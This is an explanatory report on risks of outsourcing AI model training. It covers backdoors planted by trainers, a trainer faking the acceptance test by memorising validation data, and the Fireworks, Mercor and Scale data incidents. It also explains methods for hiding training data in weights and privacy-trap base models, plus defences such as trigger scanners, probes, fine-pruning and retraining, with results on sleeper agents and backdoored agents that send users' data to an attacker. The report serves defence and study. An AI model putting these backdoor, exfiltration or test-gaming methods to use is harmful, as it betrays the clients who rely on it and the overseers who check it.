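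If the client kept a copy of the original model, it could compare the two versions' answers. But the update was supposed to change the model, so some differences are normal, and a careful attacker can keep them small. Lv and colleagues backdoored networks without the original training data, then measured how closely their outputs on ordinary inputs followed those of the originals. Most scored above 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern of outputs. A client who compares the versions only on ordinary inputs is therefore unlikely to notice the backdoor.

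### Why the client should keep the validation set

The validation set gives the trainer a different kind of power. Liu and colleagues repeated their attack, this time also retraining the model on the data they would later use to test it. The next table compares the results, with the honest accuracies calculated from the changes they reported.

| Task | Accuracy, honest model | Accuracy, backdoor without data | Accuracy, backdoor with test data | Trigger success without data | Trigger success with test data |
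|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 78.0% | 75.4% | 79.6% | 95.5% | 67.2% |
| Speech | 99.0% | 96.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Age | 55.8% | 55.6% | 63.7% | 100% | 84.9% |
| Sentiment | 79.0% | 75.5% | 79.3% | 90.8% | 80.1% |

Every tampered model trained on the test data matched or beat the honest one's test score. Liu and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the models are better at classifying new inputs, since they had already seen the test examples. The trigger worked less often, but a client comparing scores might well have preferred the tampered version.

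A trainer who simply wants to save money can use the same trick. Suppose the client asks for 88% accuracy and the trainer stops early with a model that would score 84%. If the trainer also makes the model memorise a share $m$ of the validation examples, the score becomes

$$m + (1-m) \times 0.84$$

This reaches 0.88 when $m$ is 0.25, so memorising a quarter of the examples is enough. The acceptance test gave the client some protection against skimping, but the client loses that protection by handing over the validation set. The client may then have no independent evidence of how well the model works.

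The remedy is to split the data into three parts before any of it leaves the client's systems. The trainer receives one part for training and can also receive a second, smaller part for comparing settings and deciding when to stop. The client withholds the third part, both examples and labels, for the acceptance test.

A random split can still leak test data if the dataset contains near-duplicates. All photographs of the same stop sign, or all records of the same patient, should go into the same part. Otherwise, the trainer holds close copies of the test examples, and a model that has memorised them will score higher than it should.

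The final part also needs to be large enough to measure accuracy precisely. Going from 1,000 examples to 4,000 halves the chance variation in measured accuracy, to about half a percentage point for a model that is right 90% of the time. If the trainer hosts the model, the client has to send the test inputs to the trainer's machines and should treat them as known to the trainer from then on. The client can hold some back for later checks. A client that has already shared all its data can collect and label new examples.

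This protects the accuracy figure and nothing more, so the client still needs other checks for backdoors.

### The limits of withholding data

Some attackers don't need to see the training data. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020), the attacker controls only the code that computes the loss. The client runs that code on its own data, and the code creates poisoned examples during training. The attacker sees neither the data nor the finished model. A client that uses someone else's software to train in its own data centre can therefore be exposed even if no files leave it.

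An outsider who slips examples into the training set can also attack the model without seeing the rest of the data. In *DFB* (2023), the attacker knows only which class to target and plants correctly labelled examples. The paper reports a higher success rate than two earlier attacks that used the training set. Cryptographers have also designed a backdoor, based on digital signatures, that needs no training data.

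Withholding data can hurt the defence as well. According to Cao and colleagues, the existing methods for checking and cleaning a finished model depend on clean data. Some reconstruct a possible trigger and retrain the model to ignore it. Others fine-tune the model on fresh examples or remove units that look suspicious. An auditor with no examples can't use these methods properly or measure whether a repair has ruined the model's accuracy.

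*FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a detector that needs no clean data, and it outperformed some detectors that do. If an auditor does need examples, a modest clean sample may be enough, so the client need not send the entire training set. That sample would also be enough for many attacks, but the client can share more data with an auditor who cannot change the model than with a contractor who will return new weights.

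An attacker who can change a model's weights can plant a backdoor without the original training data. Having the data only preserves about one more percentage point of accuracy and allows a smaller or more natural trigger. Restricting who can change the weights therefore protects the client more than restricting who can read the training set. The data helps more when an attacker wants to mislead a model it cannot access. The validation examples are nearly indispensable for faking the acceptance test, and they are also the part of the data that a client can most easily keep to itself.

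## How does handed-over training data get out?

Training data is worth stealing even for someone with no interest in backdoors, because it can contain identity documents, private conversations and working passwords. It can get out when someone breaks into the trainer's systems, when the trainer uses it for its own purposes, or when someone recovers it from the trained model.

### Two break-ins at Fireworks

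Fireworks, which fine-tunes and hosts open-weight models, suffered two breaches in October 2026. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reconstructs the dates from notices that Fireworks and its customers published. On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs in some customers' accounts, where customers had stored secrets such as the keys their programs use to log in to other services.

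The second breach started at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A client could have vetted Fireworks carefully without learning about this provider. Attackers hit the provider on October 23 and used it the next day to reach Fireworks' development machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, they gained access to tens of thousands of files.

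TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that Fireworks at first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. On November 9, 34 days after the first discovery, the company reported that the attackers had reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and "incomplete models".

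That last phrase could mean model files with parts missing, which may be useless, or models that were still in training, which may already work and may have memorised some of their training data. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* simply lists model weights among the losses. UNN describes the models as partially created, which favours the second reading, but its wording is translated from a second-hand report.

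Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that Fireworks also said it had found no impact on its inference and training products. This can be true even though datasets got out, since a thief can copy stored files without touching the training software. None of these accounts mentions a tampered model.

Fireworks blamed a financially motivated group that wanted to resell access to large language models at the victims' expense, a practice called LLMjacking. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites investigators at Google and its security firm Mandiant, who saw such attacks run up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. If Fireworks is right, the attackers mainly wanted keys and computing power and got the training data as a by-product. A client therefore can't assume its data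 is safe just because nobody would target it.

### What three customers lost

Uber, Notion and Cursor all traced losses of their own to Fireworks, although David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. They used Fireworks for different purposes, some of them unrelated to training.

| Customer | Use of Fireworks | What the attackers reached | When the scope emerged |
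|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Custom models, according to Fireworks; the link to the stolen records is unclear | Names, addresses, birth dates and driver's licence numbers | Told on October 9; filed notices with US states on November 10 |
| Notion | Classifying AI queries for a usage report; answering queries with open-weight models | Transcripts of chats with Notion's AI | Told on November 2; list of exposed data confirmed on November 8 |
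| Cursor | Training and inference | Records of coding-agent sessions, some containing credentials | Published its full account on November 13 |

Uber kept the licence records in a cloud storage environment it had set up for Fireworks. Fireworks (2026) named Uber in a July press release as a company that trains and serves custom models on its platform, but that doesn't establish that the records were training data. Notion's data was a by-product of running models, and a client that only sends queries to a hosted model runs much the same risk.

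The attacker read Uber's data on October 7, the day after Uber's contractor, Fireworks, discovered the misuse and started to contain it. Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access, but they did not go off because the attacker logged in with Fireworks' own credentials, as UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers* explains. David recommends limiting the networks from which a vendor's key works, so that a stolen key is useless elsewhere. That would not stop an attacker who is already inside the vendor's network.

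Early reports of the Uber theft counted 7,870 people, but those figures came from only three states. Uber later told Oregon's attorney general that it had notified 149,346 people. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) also puts the number at over 149,000.

Notion heard from Fireworks 27 days after the first discovery and nine days after the second breach. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* gives a timeline of the following week. At first, the developers thought only synthetic test data was involved. Notion cut its connection and deleted its files from Fireworks on November 3, learned on November 6 that real customer records might be among the leaked data, and began notifying customers on November 9. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that the transcripts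 came from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces and that nobody could link most of them to a particular customer. The transcripts still contained whatever people had typed, including any passwords.

All three companies had to wait for Fireworks to work out what had happened on machines they could not inspect, even though they were the ones legally required to notify people whose data had leaked. A client that keeps its own list of every file it has sent and every key it has issued can assume that all of them were exposed and start responding on the first day.

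### From stolen data to a tampered product

Cursor makes a programming editor with built-in AI. Its losses began with an access key it had issued to Fireworks. The key opened a storage bucket, a shared cloud folder that Cursor used to pass data to Fireworks. The key was read-only, so whoever held it could copy files but not change them.

The bucket contained traces, records of what users and Cursor's coding agent did during a session. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that most dated from 2025 and all came from people who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* adds that Cursor could use their data for training, and that the traces came from fewer than 0.05% of users.

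Some traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. Cursor said this affected fewer than 0.01% of its customers. The attacker used those credentials to get into online tools that Cursor used internally, and found old source code, customer-support records and more credentials that users had sent to the support team. Cursor noticed the unusual activity, revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the exposed credentials. According to TecnoAndroid, the attacker by then had another credential, which allowed them to publish add-ons in Cursor's extension marketplace.

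On October 29, the attacker used it to replace cached copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, with a malicious version under the same name. According to Cursor's notice, quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026), the tampered extension was online from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m., about 11 hours. The extension was designed to give the attacker lasting remote access to each user's computer. Up to 5,000 users may have received it. Errors in the malicious code and missing administrator rights blocked the remote login on most Windows and Mac machines.

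Cursor announced the tampering the next day, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. Two weeks later, on November 13, Cursor publicly explained how the attacker got in, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026).

Giving Fireworks read-only access to the bucket was sensible, but it couldn't restrict what someone might do with the passwords stored there. Anyone who can read a credential may be able to use it to get whatever access it grants. A client can search its data for credentials and remove them before the hand-over, though automated searches miss unusual ones. It can also delete old data once a job is done. If the 2025 records had been deleted from the bucket, they could not have leaked from it in October 2026.

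The attacker here tampered with an extension, not a model. But if one of the exposed credentials had allowed changes to a company's stored, finished models, a thief could have replaced the weights in the same way, without any role in the training.

### When the data supplier is the weak point

The company that makes the training data can also lose it. Mercor recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to write and grade training examples for AI companies. In spring 2026 it confirmed a security incident connected to an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source package that links programs to language models. Mercor was one of many companies that used the package, and it had not been careless with a key. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor while investigating the breach.

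A supplier of training examples often knows things that a finished model does not reveal. Its instructions to graders show what a developer regards as a good answer, and its newest assignments show which weaknesses the developer is trying to fix. It also works for competing developers, so a single break-in can expose the plans of several. A developer that trains entirely on its own machines still has this problem if it buys its examples from outside.

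### When the trainer uses the data itself

A trainer can misuse data without any break-in. It might train its own models on a client's examples, or study them to learn what the client is building. The client is unlikely to find out, because the trainer's later products rarely show clearly where an improvement came from. The trainer is most tempted when it, or its owner, competes with the client.

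Scale AI, which labels and writes training data for AI developers, lost some of its largest customers because of that worry. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave, and that Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were pulling back. Google had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. OpenAI was also winding down its work with Scale, though it said it had begun doing so before the deal.

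The customers feared that Meta would learn about their research through the work they had sent to Scale. Scale said it would continue to protect their data, and nobody showed that any of it had reached Meta. The customers' reaction is evidence that large developers take conflicts of interest seriously, but it does not establish that their data was misused.

These clients had also chosen Scale before Meta owned half of it. A client can check who owns a trainer before signing, but if the owners later change, it can't take back what the trainer's staff have already learned. Google could move its work elsewhere, but a small client whose only working model is on the trainer's machines would find that harder.

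### Hiding data in the weights

Training in-house keeps the files away from an outside trainer, but the finished model can still reveal their contents. AWS warns that a model can accidentally repeat its training data. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed that someone who writes the training program can also deliberately make a model store that data.

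In this setting, the client runs the training program on its own machines, cut off from the outside world, and the attacker never sees the training. Later, the attacker gets either the finished weights or the ability to query the model, and tries to recover the training data from that alone.

The simplest method uses the least significant bits of each weight. A computer commonly stores a weight as 32 bits, of which the last 23 hold its digits in binary. Overwriting the lowest $b$ of them changes the weight by a factor of less than

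$$2^{\,b-23}$$

so with $b = 18$ no weight moves by more than about 3%. A network usually tolerates such small changes. After training, the malicious program overwrites these bits with the client's data, and anyone who obtains the weights can read it back exactly.

One of the networks that Song and colleagues used had about 460,000 weights. Storing 18 bits of data in each weight gives room for 8.3 million bits, or about one megabyte. The network sorted small colour photographs of 3,072 bytes each, so its weights could hold about 337 of them uncompressed. Storing data this way had almost no effect on the network's accuracy.

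Current models have room for far more data. Many store each weight in a 16-bit format with only seven bits for the digits, and overwriting the lowest two changes a weight by at most about 3%. A model with 8 billion weights could hold two gigabytes of data this way, much more than a typical fine-tuning dataset. This is an estimate, because Song and colleagues did not test models of that size.

A careful client can defeat this method by overwriting the lowest bits with random ones before anyone else sees the weights. That costs no more accuracy than the attack did. Song and colleagues therefore also designed methods that store the data in the larger part of each weight. One adds a term to the loss that training minimises:

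$$C(\Theta, s) = -\lambda \, \frac{\left|\sum_i (\theta_i - \bar{\theta})(s_i - \bar{s})\right|}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_i - \bar{\theta})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Here $s_i$ are the values to hide, such as the brightness of pixels, $\theta_i$ are the weights that will hold them, and a bar marks an average. The fraction measures the correlation between the two lists, meaning how closely they rise and fall together. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by making the weights correlate with the pixel values. The attacker later rescales the weights to the range of pixel values to recover an approximate picture. Another version stores one bit in the sign of each weight.

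Legitimate training programs also often add a term to the loss, usually to keep the weights small, so a client who skims the code may see nothing odd. The client is more likely to detect tampering by examining the trained weights, since their distribution can differ from that of a normally trained model.

If the attacker can only query the model, the training program can instead generate extra inputs from a random sequence that the attacker can reproduce, and give them labels that encode the client's data. With ten possible labels, each input's label can hold three bits. The network learns these labels along with its real task. The attacker then submits the same inputs and reads the data from the labels the model returns. One of those 3,072-byte photographs would take 8,192 queries, so this is slow for images, but a few hundred queries could recover a short piece of text.

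All of these methods work because a network has more capacity than its task requires. Song and colleagues' altered models performed about as well as ordinary ones, so an acceptance test would not expose them. Keeping the data on the client's machines therefore protects it only if the client knows what the training program does, or never gives the program's author access to the finished model.

### Base models that collect fine-tuning data

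Even a client that writes all its own code usually starts from someone else's model. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Feng and Tramèr altered the weights of a base model so that it would record individual examples during fine-tuning.

They relied on the ordinary training rule. Take a unit in the network whose output is

$$h(x) = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

If an example $x$ switches the unit on, and $g$ is the rate at which the loss changes with $h$, one step of training with learning rate $\eta$ changes the unit's weights and bias to

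$$w' = w - \eta g x, \qquad b' = b - \eta g$$

The change in the weights is therefore a scaled copy of the example, and the change in the bias gives the scale. The attacker made the base model and so knows $w$ and $b$. Once it has the fine-tuned weights, it can compute

$$x = \frac{w' - w}{b' - b}$$

Later training steps would normally overwrite this copy. Feng and Tramèr prevented that by setting up the rest of the network so that the first example to switch the unit on also pushes it far below zero. The unit then stays off for all later examples, so its gradient is zero and the copy remains until the end of training. They called such a unit a data trap.

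Each trap holds at most one example, so the number of traps limits how much the attacker can steal. If two examples in the same batch activate the same trap, it records a mixture of them. The attacker must also set the threshold without seeing the data, so that some examples activate the trap but not too many at once. Feng and Tramèr still recovered training examples from both image and text models. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, can limit such leaks, but they warned that its looser settings give little protection when the base model is untrustworthy.

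The attacker needs the fine-tuned weights to read the traps directly, and gets them if the client publishes the model or hosts it with the attacker. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to steal fine-tuning data through queries alone, even if the client keeps the weights private.

Before releasing a language model, its creator can use its own data to train the model to follow a secret instruction. The instruction gives an opening word, and the model learns to respond with a query from its training data that begins with that word. A client then downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private examples and puts it online. The creator submits the instruction repeatedly, each time with a different common opening word, and the model responds with the client's queries.

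Zhang and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. Their best result in what they considered practical conditions was to recover 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning queries word for word. In more favourable conditions, it was 94.9%. They did not recover the answers that the client had paired with the queries, but a customer's question can be the sensitive part, and the attacker can put the stolen questions to the model to get similar answers. They also tried to detect the backdoor, but an improved attack could evade the detector.

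The client in this case did nearly everything right by keeping the data in its own building, running its own code and withholding the weights. The data leaks because of a behaviour the model already had when it arrived, and fine-tuning gave the model the client's data to leak. Nobody has reported finding such a trap in a popular open-weight model, but a client is unlikely to come across the instruction that triggers it by chance.

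### Data released to a secret signature

A patient tester might still find a secret instruction made of ordinary words. But cryptographers proved in 2025 that someone can build a prediction service that behaves normally for most users and releases its training set to anyone who presents a secret signature.

A digital signature is a string of characters that only the holder of a private key can produce, but anyone with the matching public key can check. The service's program could contain the public key and check every query for a valid signature hidden in it. If it found one, it would return the next piece of the training data, and otherwise the model's normal answer. To trigger the release without the private key, a tester would have to forge a signature, which takes about $2^{128}$ attempts at the usual security level. A computer making a billion attempts a second since the beginning of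 the universe would have completed about one trillionth of them.

Testing by queries therefore won't work, whatever questions an auditor chooses. Logs of past queries won't help much either if the signature looks like random noise in an image or an account number in a text. The auditor has to examine the program that answers the queries.

A trainer that already has the data doesn't need such a device, but it would be useful to an employee who wants an outside accomplice to collect the data later, or to a vendor whose software the client runs in its own data centre. With the vendor's software, the data stays in the client's building until someone retrieves it through the public page that customers use.

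The longer a model's answers are, the faster its training data can get out through them. A language model that returns 1,000 words at a time could release an entire dataset of 5,000 examples of 500 words each in 2,500 queries, fewer than a busy service receives in a minute. A classifier with ten labels reveals about three bits per answer, so it would need around 40 million queries to release the same dataset. Limiting the number of queries per user can therefore protect a classifier's data for a long time, but does little to protect a language model's.

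## Can the client find or remove a backdoor after delivery?

A client that receives the weights can query the model, record how each unit responds to an input, alter the weights and train the model further. But it rarely knows the trigger, and it has no honestly trained copy of the model to compare with. It has some clean data if it held back a test set. To interpret a defence's success rate, the client needs to know whether the researchers knew the trigger, had an honestly trained copy or had clean data.

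### Searching for the trigger

For an image classifier, the client can compute the smallest change that makes the model assign a given label to most clean images, and repeat this for every label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be the trigger or something close to it. The client needs the weights and some clean images for this search, but doesn't need to know the trigger or have a backdoor-free model.

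This kind of search is practical for a sign classifier because it has only a few labels. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the search works poorly at that scale. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example of a backdoor the client would have to find. The model correctly names Lima as the capital of Peru even when the user suggests Quito, but it agrees with the user if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:".

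Bullwinkel's team, which works at Microsoft, avoids most of the search by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. In the team's tests, backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the outputs. It places each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary questions $p$ from a set $P$ and computes

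$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \gamma L_{attn}(x,p) + \delta L_{ent}(x,p) + \zeta L_{div}(x,p) \right]$$

$L_{attn}$ is low when the model largely ignores the candidate while processing the question. $L_{ent}$ is low when the model's next words become nearly certain, and $L_{div}$ is low when its normal answer becomes very unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the three terms. A real trigger tends to lower all three, so the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest totals sharply changes the model's answers.

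The team tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat one hostile sentence. It found 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about once in 18 tries. A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner found a working trigger in five of them.

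The team needed the weights and a few simple questions for this, but no trigger, clean training data or honest reference model. An ordinary client is in a position close to that. In the insecure-code test, however, the last step counted security flaws in the generated programs, so the team had to know what kind of harm to measure. A client who didn't know what a backdoor might do would have to test for several kinds of harm.

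Many backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their trigger, so a client can use the scanner to expose one without recovering the exact phrase. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Backdoors triggered by a theme instead of a phrase are difficult to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes one that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to this theme, and even that text would not have activated the backdoor. This tested only the scanner's first step, but the later steps can't rank a trigger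 that never appears in the outputs.

Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender already knows the bad behaviour and only has to find out when it occurs. They recovered the themes of triggers in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware*, a 2026 conference paper, instead trains a poisoned model further until it can state its own trigger.

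Size is a further difficulty. The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion weights. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored models of 671 billion weights each. Entrants had all the weights and knew that there was a backdoor to find, which a client may not know. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the entrant zxsimon, lists automated random prompting among the approaches that did not quite work.

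### Watching the model's internal activity

In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried to detect when a backdoored language model was about to misbehave. They used a linear probe, which multiplies the model's internal values by fixed numbers and adds the results into a score. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a triggered prompt scored higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. This held even when the researchers built the probe from generic pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger.

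The defender thus needs the weights but not the trigger. But the probe reacts only when someone submits a prompt containing the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect the defender to have such prompts. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same limit in BERT, an older language model whose attention concentrated on the trigger only when the trigger was present. A client therefore can't use a probe to clear a model at delivery. The client has to run the probe on every query for as long as it uses the model.

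Even then, the probe may miss part of how the backdoor works. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced how a trigger switched a model's output from one language to another, and found a signal that helped cause the switch but that probes couldn't detect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) had more success with a similar backdoor. It used a second network to break the model's internal activity into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, and switching off certain others suppressed the behaviour. But the researchers knew the trigger and compared prompts with and without it, which a client can't do.

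### Pruning unused neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) studied how a client who outsourced training could remove a backdoor. It assumed that the client had the model's weights and a clean validation set, but did not know the trigger and had no backdoor-free version of the network.

That earlier work had found neurons that became active only when the sticker was present, which suggested removing the neurons that clean inputs don't activate. The client runs its validation images through the network and records the average output of each neuron in one of the later layers. It then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and measures accuracy as it goes. Since the client can't tell when the backdoor stops working, it continues until accuracy has dropped by a set amount.

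With the loss of accuracy limited to 4 percentage points, pruning reduced the success rate of a face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%, a speech backdoor from 77% to 13%, and a road-sign backdoor from 98% to 35%. Each backdoor survived until pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's units, so the networks had a lot of spare capacity.

A trainer who expects pruning can make the backdoor use the same units as the network's normal work. The team built such an attack and found that pruning damaged the normal work before it damaged the backdoor. By the time the face-recognition backdoor failed, accuracy on ordinary faces had fallen below 23%.

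Retraining the whole network on clean examples has the opposite weakness. Clean examples never activate a separate backdoor unit, so retraining leaves its weights unchanged, as with the data traps described earlier.

Fine-pruning first removes the units that only the backdoor uses, then trains the network further, which changes the units that the backdoor shares with the network's normal task. The table shows how often each backdoor worked, first in its original form and then in the form designed to survive pruning.

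| Network | Form of backdoor | No defence | Retraining only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Original | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Pruning-resistant | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Original | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | Pruning-resistant | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Road signs | Original | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Road signs | Pruning-resistant | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never lowered accuracy by more than 0.2 points and took minutes, whereas training a large image network from scratch takes days. It was least effective against the road-sign backdoor, partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. The attack's score is the share of accuracy lost when a sticker is placed on the sign, and a sticker can lower accuracy even in a network without a backdoor because it covers part of the sign. In the 2017 experiment, that effect alone would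 have given a score of 9%. A score of 29% after fine-pruning therefore means that much of the backdoor had gone, but not all of it.

Liu and colleagues did not claim that their defense is guaranteed to work, and they tested it on only one general type of network, the kind commonly used for images. The trainer chooses the weights from which the client's retraining starts, and might find weights that keep the backdoor intact through retraining. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) applies pruning to language models, and reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the backdoors it studied.

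### Other inputs that activate the same backdoor

That finding matters because the figures above describe only the original trigger. If other inputs activate the same backdoor, a repair can look complete when it isn't. In March 2026, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, tested this on small image networks. They compared the network's internal values near its output for clean images and for the same images with the trigger, and calculated the direction in which the trigger moves them:

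$$d = \frac{\mu_{trig} - \mu_{clean}}{\lVert \mu_{trig} - \mu_{clean} \rVert}$$

Each $\mu$ is an average over many images. A computer search then found small changes to each clean image that moved its internal values in direction $d$ and towards the attacker's label. Abad and colleagues call these changes alternative triggers.

Abad and colleagues applied two published repairs to networks that sort photographs into ten classes. The first, BAN, retrains the network on a small clean sample while disturbing its units. The second, NAD, retrains it to imitate a network without a backdoor, which an outsourcing client doesn't have. After the repairs, the original triggers worked 8% to 21% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. Alternative triggers still worked on 63% to 87% of images. The researchers also gave the defender the original trigger and retrained the network to ignore it. This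 usually disabled that trigger, but many alternatives still worked.

It is less clear how much of the 63% to 87% is due to the old backdoor. Honestly trained networks also have adversarial examples, and for one of the unrepaired networks, a search that ignored direction $d$ reached the attacker's label on 98% of images. Abad and colleagues do not report the same search on an honestly trained network, so some of that success may come from ordinary weakness. The alternative triggers are also less convenient for an attacker than a sticker, because the search must compute a new one for each image from the network's weights and the original trigger.

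Still, a client shouldn't assume a repair is complete because one trigger has stopped working. The same result makes detection easier, since the client can reject the model after finding any input that activates the backdoor.

### Retraining on clean data

Many clients retrain a delivered model to adapt it to a new task. BadNets, the paper that described the stop-sign backdoor, tested whether a backdoor would survive this. The test started with a US road-sign network in which a yellow sticker caused random wrong answers, and adapted it to Swedish signs. The imagined client had clean Swedish photographs but did not know about the trigger. It retrained the last three layers from scratch and kept the earlier ones, as was common practice. For comparison, a US network without the backdoor was retrained in the same way.

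| Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| From the honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The sticker lowered the honest network's accuracy by 2.5 points and the backdoored network's by 13.3. The client would have had no reason to suspect the backdoored network, because it was more accurate than the honest one on clean signs. Retraining had greatly weakened the backdoor, since the US version got only 1.3% of marked signs right. The backdoor survived because the units that respond to the sticker were in the layers the client had kept. When the researchers strengthened those units before delivery, accuracy on marked Swedish signs fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

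Retraining every layer doesn't reliably remove a backdoor from a language model. In a 2024 study, Anthropic tried several standard kinds of safety training on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that none removed the backdoors, and that training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved removal when the defender didn't know the trigger. This method disturbs the values the model computes internally to provoke a chosen kind of bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. The defender still has to choose which behaviour to target.

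Retraining can activate a backdoor, so a client should test the model again after any attempt to clean it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that becomes active when someone fine-tunes the model.

### Backdoors in agents

A backdoor is more serious in an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by using a web browser or calling other software, known as tools. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made agents send users' private information to an attacker's server. They added poisoned examples to the recordings of completed tasks used to train the agents.

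Adding 40 poisoned recordings to 4,000 clean ones had no effect on an agent that used shop software. Adding 80 made the backdoor work 1% of the time, and adding 100 made it work 97% of the time. For a web-browsing agent with about 45,000 recordings, the backdoor began to work at 225 poisoned recordings and worked 99% of the time at 454. The backdoored agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data.

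Boisvert and colleagues then retrained poisoned agents on thousands of clean examples, without the trigger. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in the tool-using agents and every time in the web agents. Poisoned examples had made up a quarter or half of these agents' original training data, which may have made the backdoors unusually persistent. But a tool-using agent trained on only 5% poisoned data kept its backdoor through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing clean tasks. Its success on those tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the backdoor's success rate stayed above 99%. The trigger never appeared during this training, so the reward never discouraged the bad behaviour.

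The team also screened the training data with four guardrail models, which are language models built to flag harmful content. None found more than 8% of the directly poisoned recordings. One flagged 52% of the harmless shop recordings, apparently because they contained addresses and card numbers. Screening worked better when the attacker had planted instructions in web pages that an agent visited while making the recordings. One guardrail caught 69% of these poisoned recordings without a false alarm, but more than 370 remained. A client can screen only the data it holds, and a dishonest trainer would not send back the examples it had added.

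A detector that examines weights failed in a different way. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tool-use tasks and all harmless web tasks, so its alarms barely distinguished attacks from normal use. The detector subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned ones, finds the main directions of change, and flags inputs that align unusually strongly with them. It therefore needs both versions of the model and a clean sample to establish what is normal. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the clean samples, which differed from the tasks the agents actually performed. A client with more representative data might do better.

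### When the client never receives the weights

Clients of many fine-tuning services can't use most of these methods because they can only query the model. Microsoft states that its scanner doesn't work in that case. ICLScan, a detector that needs only queries, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested ICLScan, it found none of their backdoored models unless they supplied the exact bad behaviour. When they did, it found between none and two thirds of the models, depending on the model family.

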